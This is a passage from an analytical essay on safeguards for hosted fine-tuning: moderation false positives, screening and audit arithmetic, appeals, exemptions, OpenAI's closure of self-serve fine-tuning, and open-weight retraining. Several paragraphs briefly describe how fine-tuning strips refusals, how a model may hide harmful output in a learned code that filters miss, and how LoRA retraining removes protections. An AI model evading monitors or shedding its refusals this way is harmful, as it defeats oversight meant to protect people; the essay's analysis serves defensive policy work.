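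Dataset screening may also block legitimate jobs from groups that are often targets of abuse. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services. All five too often flagged content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, replies that argued against hate speech, and slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed. A charity that wanted a model to answer racist comments could therefore have its best training examples rejected.

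### Screening first and auditing the rest

A provider can save its reviewers' time by running a lightweight screen on every job, auditing only the jobs that fail it, and sending a job to a person only if the audit also flags it. This can work because, as *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) explains, limiting checks to situations where an attack is more likely raises the share of attacks among the cases checked, so a higher proportion of alarms are correct.

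Suppose again that 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful, and that the first screen flags 90% of the harmful jobs and 10% of the legitimate ones. It sends 9 harmful and 999 legitimate jobs to the auditing agent. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the agent flags about 5 of the harmful jobs and 10 of the legitimate ones. Reviewers then examine 15 jobs, a third of them harmful. If the agent audited every job, they would have to examine 106, of which one in 19 would be harmful. At $1 an audit, the first screen also cuts the cost of auditing from $10,000 to about $1,000.

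The table assumes that a review takes two hours. In every row, it treats the checks as independent on harmful jobs.

| Arrangement | Harmful jobs flagged | Legitimate jobs flagged | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every job | 5.6 | 100 | 211 hours |
| Screen first, mistakes independent | 5.1 | 10 | 30 hours |
| Screen first, 70 of the audit's 100 false alarms also fail the screen | 5.1 | 70 | 150 hours |
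| Screen first, all 100 also fail the screen | 5.1 | 100 | 210 hours |

The saving depends almost entirely on whether the two checks make mistakes about the same customers. If F₁ is the first check's false positive rate and F₂|₁ is the second check's rate among the legitimate jobs that the first has flagged, the share of legitimate jobs that both flag is

$$F_{\text{both}} = F_1 \times F_{2|1} \le \min(F_1, F_2)$$

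If the first screen and the audit make independent mistakes, they wrongly block 10% × 1%, or 0.1%, of legitimate jobs. In the worst case, the first screen flags every legitimate job that the audit would wrongly block, and the rate is 1%, the same as for the audit alone.

The assumed 90% detection rate is also optimistic, because cheap screens are bad at detecting harmful data that looks harmless. If the screen catches only three of the ten harmful jobs, the audit covers only those three and flags fewer than two. Auditing every job is therefore safer if the provider can afford it.

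A person then has to make the final decision. Suppose the reviewers clear 95% of the legitimate jobs they see and block 90% of the harmful ones. If they review all 106 flags from auditing every job, they block about five legitimate jobs and five harmful ones. About 95 honest customers get their models after a delay instead of losing them.

### Why two checks can make the same mistake

Different checks often rely on the same features. Hartmann and colleagues found that moderation services frequently relied on words for particular groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. A second service that relies on the same words will repeat the first one's mistake, even if another company built it.

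Running the same check again usually helps even less. Tuzhykov sent the same 2,332 test messages to the service three times, and its decision changed for only 3.2% of them. If the service flags a harmless message once, it will therefore probably flag it again. Auditing agents vary more between runs, so repeating an audit can help, but Egler and colleagues warn that combining audits may also "amplify poor reasoning".

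Two checks are less likely to share a mistake if they examine different things. A screen may reject Ayala's file because the posts are violent, while a test of the finished model could show that it only labels the posts and still refuses to write threats. But Microsoft stops a rejected job before training, so there is no model to test. A provider could instead train the model and withhold it until it has been tested, but would then pay to train some models it never releases.

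The rule for combining verdicts matters as well. If failing either of two checks is enough to block a job, false positives add up:

$$F_{\text{either}} = F_1 + F_2 - F_{\text{both}}$$

If a job must pass every check, two checks with false positive rates of 1% each can block almost 2% of legitimate jobs. Microsoft uses this kind of rule, since a job can fail on either its data or the finished model. The rule catches more harmful jobs, but a provider that keeps adding checks will also wrongly block more customers.

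More elaborate ways of combining checks can also increase false positives. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of detectors for AI-generated images had 9.4 times the false positive rate of one of the detectors used alone. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the combination's alerts would be correct, compared with 57% for the single detector.

### Appeals

An appeal lets a customer challenge a mistaken block that the provider's own review missed. To be useful, it needs a reviewer who did not make the original decision, a deadline, and enough information for the customer to respond to the reason for the block. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a customer who had asked OpenAI to exempt a dataset reported receiving no reply or acknowledgement after almost three weeks.

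*Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* says OpenAI's checks sometimes flag safe text because the company prefers to err on the side of caution. Users of the Playground, a web page for trying out models, can click a thumbs-down icon when a warning is wrong. This feedback may help OpenAI improve its classifier, but a business that has lost a fine-tuned model needs someone to reconsider its case.

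Reviewing only the blocked jobs that customers appeal takes less work than reviewing every flag, partly because some honest customers don't appeal. Suppose a provider automatically blocks all 106 flagged jobs, and all six malicious customers and half of the 100 honest ones appeal. Reviewers then have 56 cases instead of 106, but the other 50 honest customers lose their models without a review. Many of those 50 are probably small firms, since a large customer can call its account manager.

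Successful appeals also show the provider where its check goes wrong. If most of them come from content moderation teams, the provider can adjust the check for that kind of work. It cannot calculate its false positive rate from successful appeals, because it does not know how many wrongly blocked customers did not appeal.

### Exemptions for a stated purpose

A customer who will always need violent examples should not have to appeal after every job. The provider can approve an exemption in advance for one project, one category of content and a limited period. For Ayala's classifier, it could raise the violence threshold on the training file and leave the other thresholds unchanged. The provider would still test the finished model.

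Classifiers are especially suitable for this because a provider can verify part of the stated purpose automatically. If the customer says the model will sort posts into five categories, every answer in the training file should be one of five labels. The provider can also restrict the finished model to those labels, so that it cannot write a death threat even if training has weakened its refusals.

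An exemption is riskier for a security firm whose model has to write code, because the provider cannot limit the model's answers to a few labels. The provider has to rely more on vetting the customer, which tends to exclude small firms. An employee of the firm, or someone who steals access to its account, could also use the exemption to train a harmful model. This misuse is easier to notice if the provider records exactly which data and purpose the exemption covers.

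OpenAI has based some exceptions on trust. In wguo6358's thread, an OpenAI employee explained that customers could not train on images of people unless they were "at a high enough trust tier". This rule is simple to administer, but it can block a new customer who has an excellent reason to use such images while allowing a trusted customer who may not have a good one.

### Restricting a model instead of refusing it

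A provider that is unsure about a job can release the model with restrictions. It might limit access to the customer's own staff, strictly filter every request and response, or allow only certain kinds of output until a reviewer has decided. OpenAI already responds gradually to suspicious use of GPT-5, warning an organisation before ending its access.

Whether a restriction is better than a refusal depends on what each costs. Let H be the harm that blocking a harmful job prevents and C the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking every flagged job does more good than harm only if

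$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{\text{legitimate jobs flagged}}{\text{harmful jobs flagged}}$$

With 10 harmful jobs in 10,000, the right-hand side is about 18, so a harmful job would have to do more than 18 times as much damage as a wrong refusal. That is easy to believe of a model that helps extort money from hospitals, but not of one that occasionally swears at customers. If a restriction prevented the same harm but did only a tenth as much damage to honest customers as a refusal, the ratio would only have to exceed 1.8. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* makes a similar point about banks, where more false alarms may be acceptable if the response is to call a customer back before a large transfer than if it is to block routine calls.

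However, restrictions will often prevent less harm than refusing the job. For example, a filter may miss harmful answers written in a code that the model learned during training. If an audit finds evidence of such a code, the provider should withhold the model until a reviewer has examined the job.

A strict filter is better suited to accidental damage. If the heating firm's assistant has become too willing to answer questions about burglary, the firm could use it behind such a filter while repairing the training data, and customers would still get help with their thermostats.

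## Withdrawing fine-tuning and the effect of open-weight models

Withdrawing fine-tuning blocks every harmful job and every legitimate one, so its detection rate and false positive rate are both 100%. If 10 of 10,000 jobs are harmful, withdrawal does more good than harm only if a harmful job does more than 999 times as much damage as the loss of a legitimate one. The ratio was about 18 for blocking only the jobs that an auditing agent flags. Withdrawal is easier to justify if customers can get nearly the same result another way, because losing a job then does them little harm.

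A provider can also withdraw fine-tuning partially, by turning away new customers or by keeping its strongest models out of the service.

### OpenAI's timetable and reasons

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027.

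Fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI shuts down their base models. The shutdown date for those based on several older models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, was October 23, 2026. On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A model trained just before the January 6 deadline will therefore run for little more than a week. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

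Harmful models that customers have already trained also keep running until then, so ending new jobs does not end the need for monitoring.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes an email in which OpenAI explained the closure to developers. According to the email, newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, and "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". OpenAI was therefore seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. The quoted passages do not mention misuse, and the closure notice at the top of OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives no reason.

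Customers have suggested other motives. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one wondered whether the company wanted to save money. Another, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, suspected a shortage of computing power. These are guesses, but the closure looks like a commercial decision, because a company ending the service over misuse would probably not have left it open to active customers for another eight months.

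The decline in demand is plausible but uneven. According to Sawers, Laurie Voss of Arize, an AI monitoring company, thinks most engineers now improve the prompts and tools around a model, while a few companies with their own machine learning teams train more than ever. Arize and Tessl, which published Sawers' article, both sell products for the work around the model, so they have an interest in this view. At Microsoft, davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of those two models. That is a small number of customers for Microsoft, but they evidently rely heavily on fine-tuning.

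### Who still offers it

| Provider | What customers can fine-tune | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, for active existing customers until January 6, 2027 | November 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini models, for existing customers until at least April 2027; GPT-5 with restricted access; four open-weight models | May and June 2026 |
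| Google | Gemini models, through its Vertex AI service | May 2026 |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models and some from other companies, through Bedrock | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude, through Amazon Bedrock | May 2026 |
| Thinking Machines | Open-weight models, including its own Inkling | 2026 |

The entries for Google and Anthropic are based on Sawers' article, which does not name the models. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, listed Gemini 2.0 Flash for Google and Claude 3 Haiku for Anthropic. It described Claude 3 Haiku as older and smaller than Anthropic's other models. Anthropic may have since replaced it with a newer model.

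Microsoft sets its own schedule for withdrawing OpenAI's models. New customers were due to lose the ability to fine-tune the models in the table, apart from GPT-5, when the base models retired in October 2026. According to Microsoft, existing customers can keep training until at least April 2027 and keep using their fine-tuned models until October 2027. Microsoft had already changed these dates once, having promised in February that training on GPT-4o would be available only until the end of September 2026.

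Microsoft also lets some customers apply reinforcement fine-tuning to GPT-5, which OpenAI never offered on its own self-serve platform. Microsoft listed this as a private preview, and in its May 2026 news it announced general availability with "gated" access, which presumably means customers need approval. OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning therefore moves some customers to another provider, whose checks may be stricter or looser, but people can still fine-tune OpenAI's models.

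### What customers can use instead

Prompting means putting instructions, and perhaps a few examples, into every request. The heating firm could describe its house style and include ten of its 400 support chats. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause the accidental loss of refusals that fine-tuning can. The provider also has one model to test instead of thousands of customised ones.

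OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide, which the company kept online during the closure, lists what fine-tuning adds to prompting. A customer can train on more examples than fit into one request, send shorter prompts, and keep sensitive examples out of requests. Fine-tuning can also make a small, cheap model good enough at one task to replace a large one.

The savings depend on how often the customer uses the model. Suppose each of the heating firm's chats is 250 tokens long. Training on all 400 for three epochs uses 300,000 tokens, which would have cost $7.50 at the $25 per million that OpenAI charged for fine-tuning GPT-4o in 2024. Putting ten of the chats in the prompt instead adds 2,500 tokens to every request. At $3.75 per million, the price of input to a fine-tuned GPT-4o, those tokens would cost as much as the training after 800 requests.

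A busy firm could reach 800 requests in a day, but the comparison leaves out the staff time to choose and clean 400 chats, which probably costs far more than $7.50. Microsoft also charges by the hour for hosting a fine-tuned model, even when nobody uses it. OpenAI's claim that prompting is cheaper is therefore believable for small customers, but less so for those with millions of requests.

Document retrieval is usually a better way to supply facts than fine-tuning. When someone asks about a particular thermostat, a program searches the firm's manuals for the relevant pages and adds them to the prompt. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, compares text in a prompt to open notes in an exam, and says fine-tuning suits specialised tasks and styles better than factual recall. The firm can also correct a manual without retraining the model.

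Retrieval does not reliably give a model a lasting style or teach it a new skill. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a customer who creates fictional characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote that prompts and retrieval were not enough to produce a consistent personality. This is one person's experience, and a newer model might do better, but Sanders recommends fine-tuning for this kind of use.

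Customers who still need to change the weights can train an open-weight model. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, companies choose such models partly because they can train them on their own data and run them on infrastructure they control. They also don't lose their work when a provider retires a base model. But they need people who can train and run a model, and they give up whatever the best closed models do better.

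They also give up the provider's checks. If the heating firm trains a model on its own servers, nobody else will test whether the model still refuses to help burglars. Withdrawing fine-tuning therefore reduces accidental harm if most customers switch to prompting, but could increase it if many train open-weight models without testing them.

### Are the safeguards pointless if anyone can retrain an open model?

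If a hosted service turns a customer away, they can download an open-weight model and retrain it without an account, screening or logs. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Open-model developers' own protections are unlikely to prevent retraining. In a 2025 comparison of companies, the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu had released their leading models without tamper-resistant safeguards, which are designed to survive further training.

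Retraining has also become cheap. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a square table of weights W with d rows and d columns, it learns two thin tables, B and A, and uses

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}$$

where r is much smaller than d. If d is 8,192 and r is 16, training adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of 67 million, or about 0.4%. Microsoft uses LoRA in its hosted service, but anyone can use it on a downloaded model.

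The objection applies strongly to the service OpenAI is closing. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini date from April 2025, so if open models caught up in four months, comparable ones were available from about August 2025. In that case, the safeguards would have done very little to limit a skilled malicious customer during the service's last 17 months, because that customer could have fine-tuned an open model instead.

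The four-month lag is an estimate for general ability, though, and open models may be further behind on a particular dangerous skill. If a closed model can find software vulnerabilities that no open model can, letting people use fine-tuning to remove its refusals would give criminals a capability they can't get elsewhere. Even a four-month delay could give software companies time to fix the vulnerabilities.

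This argument mostly concerns services that providers might offer in the future. GPT-5 was already about nine months old when Microsoft announced general availability of fine-tuning for it. Keeping the newest models out of fine-tuning is a partial withdrawal, and it has probably reduced the potential for misuse more than any check on training files. The safeguards will matter more if providers open stronger models to fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines has proposed doing for vetted defenders.

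The objection assumes a customer who wants a harmful model, so it does not apply to accidental harm. The heating firm does not want a harmful model. If a check finds that its assistant no longer refuses harmful requests, the firm will want to repair the assistant and has no reason to look for a service that would have missed the problem. The check is therefore just as useful when open-weight models are available.

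The two kinds of customer can be combined in a simple formula. Let M be the number of malicious jobs that the safeguards block, A the number of accidentally harmful ones, and s the share of blocked malicious customers who get an equally harmful model elsewhere. The number of harmful models prevented is

$$A + (1 - s)M$$

Suppose a provider blocks 11 fine-tuning jobs that would have produced harmful models, six deliberately and five by accident. If four of the six malicious customers then succeed with an open-weight model, the safeguards have still prevented seven of the 11 harmful models. If all six succeed, the safeguards have prevented only the five accidental ones.

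Nobody seems to have measured s. It is probably close to 1 for a criminal group with its own programmers and much lower for someone who wants to harass a former partner and has never rented a server.

This is also why providers that host open-weight models need safeguards. They supply the machines and training software that an unskilled customer lacks. If Microsoft refuses to train Llama 3.3 70B on a file of death threats, the customer can still download the model, but then has to find enough computing power and get the training to work. That will stop some people, but fewer if another host accepts the same file, so one careless provider raises s for all the others.

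### When customers can download the trained weights

A provider that keeps the trained model on its own machines can correct a mistake later, but it loses most of that control once a customer has a copy.

| Action | Model stays with the provider | Customer has downloaded it |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model for harmful behaviour | At any time | Any copy the provider kept, but with no way to change the customer's |
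| Filter and log requests | Yes | No |
| Stop a harmful model from running | Yes | No |
| Close the customer's account | Ends use of the model | Ends further training only |
| Trace the training file and customer | Yes, if the provider kept records | Yes, if the provider kept records |

Copies make a model harder to withdraw even when they stay with the provider. Microsoft lets customers copy saved versions of a model between subscriptions, so stopping a harmful model means finding every copy. But the company can search for them because they are all on its own machines.

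Tinker, Thinking Machines' fine-tuning API, lets customers download fine-tuned versions of certain open models, which makes its rules against misuse harder to enforce. If a customer runs a downloaded model on a private server, Thinking Machines will not see the requests and may never learn that the customer has broken a rule.

The provider therefore has to finish its checks before a customer downloads the weights. It could let customers use a newly trained model on its servers immediately, but release the weights only after an audit. Most honest customers would lose little, since they could keep working while they waited. If the provider discovers six months later that its checks can be bypassed, it could warn customers who downloaded affected models, which would help those who had damaged a model by accident.

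The danger added by letting customers download fine-tuned weights depends on whether the original weights are already public. According to Axios, Inkling's full weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, so a download from Tinker adds little danger. Downloading the complete trained weights of a closed model such as GPT-5 would be far more serious, because the customer would have a slightly altered GPT-5 and could retrain it without any checks.
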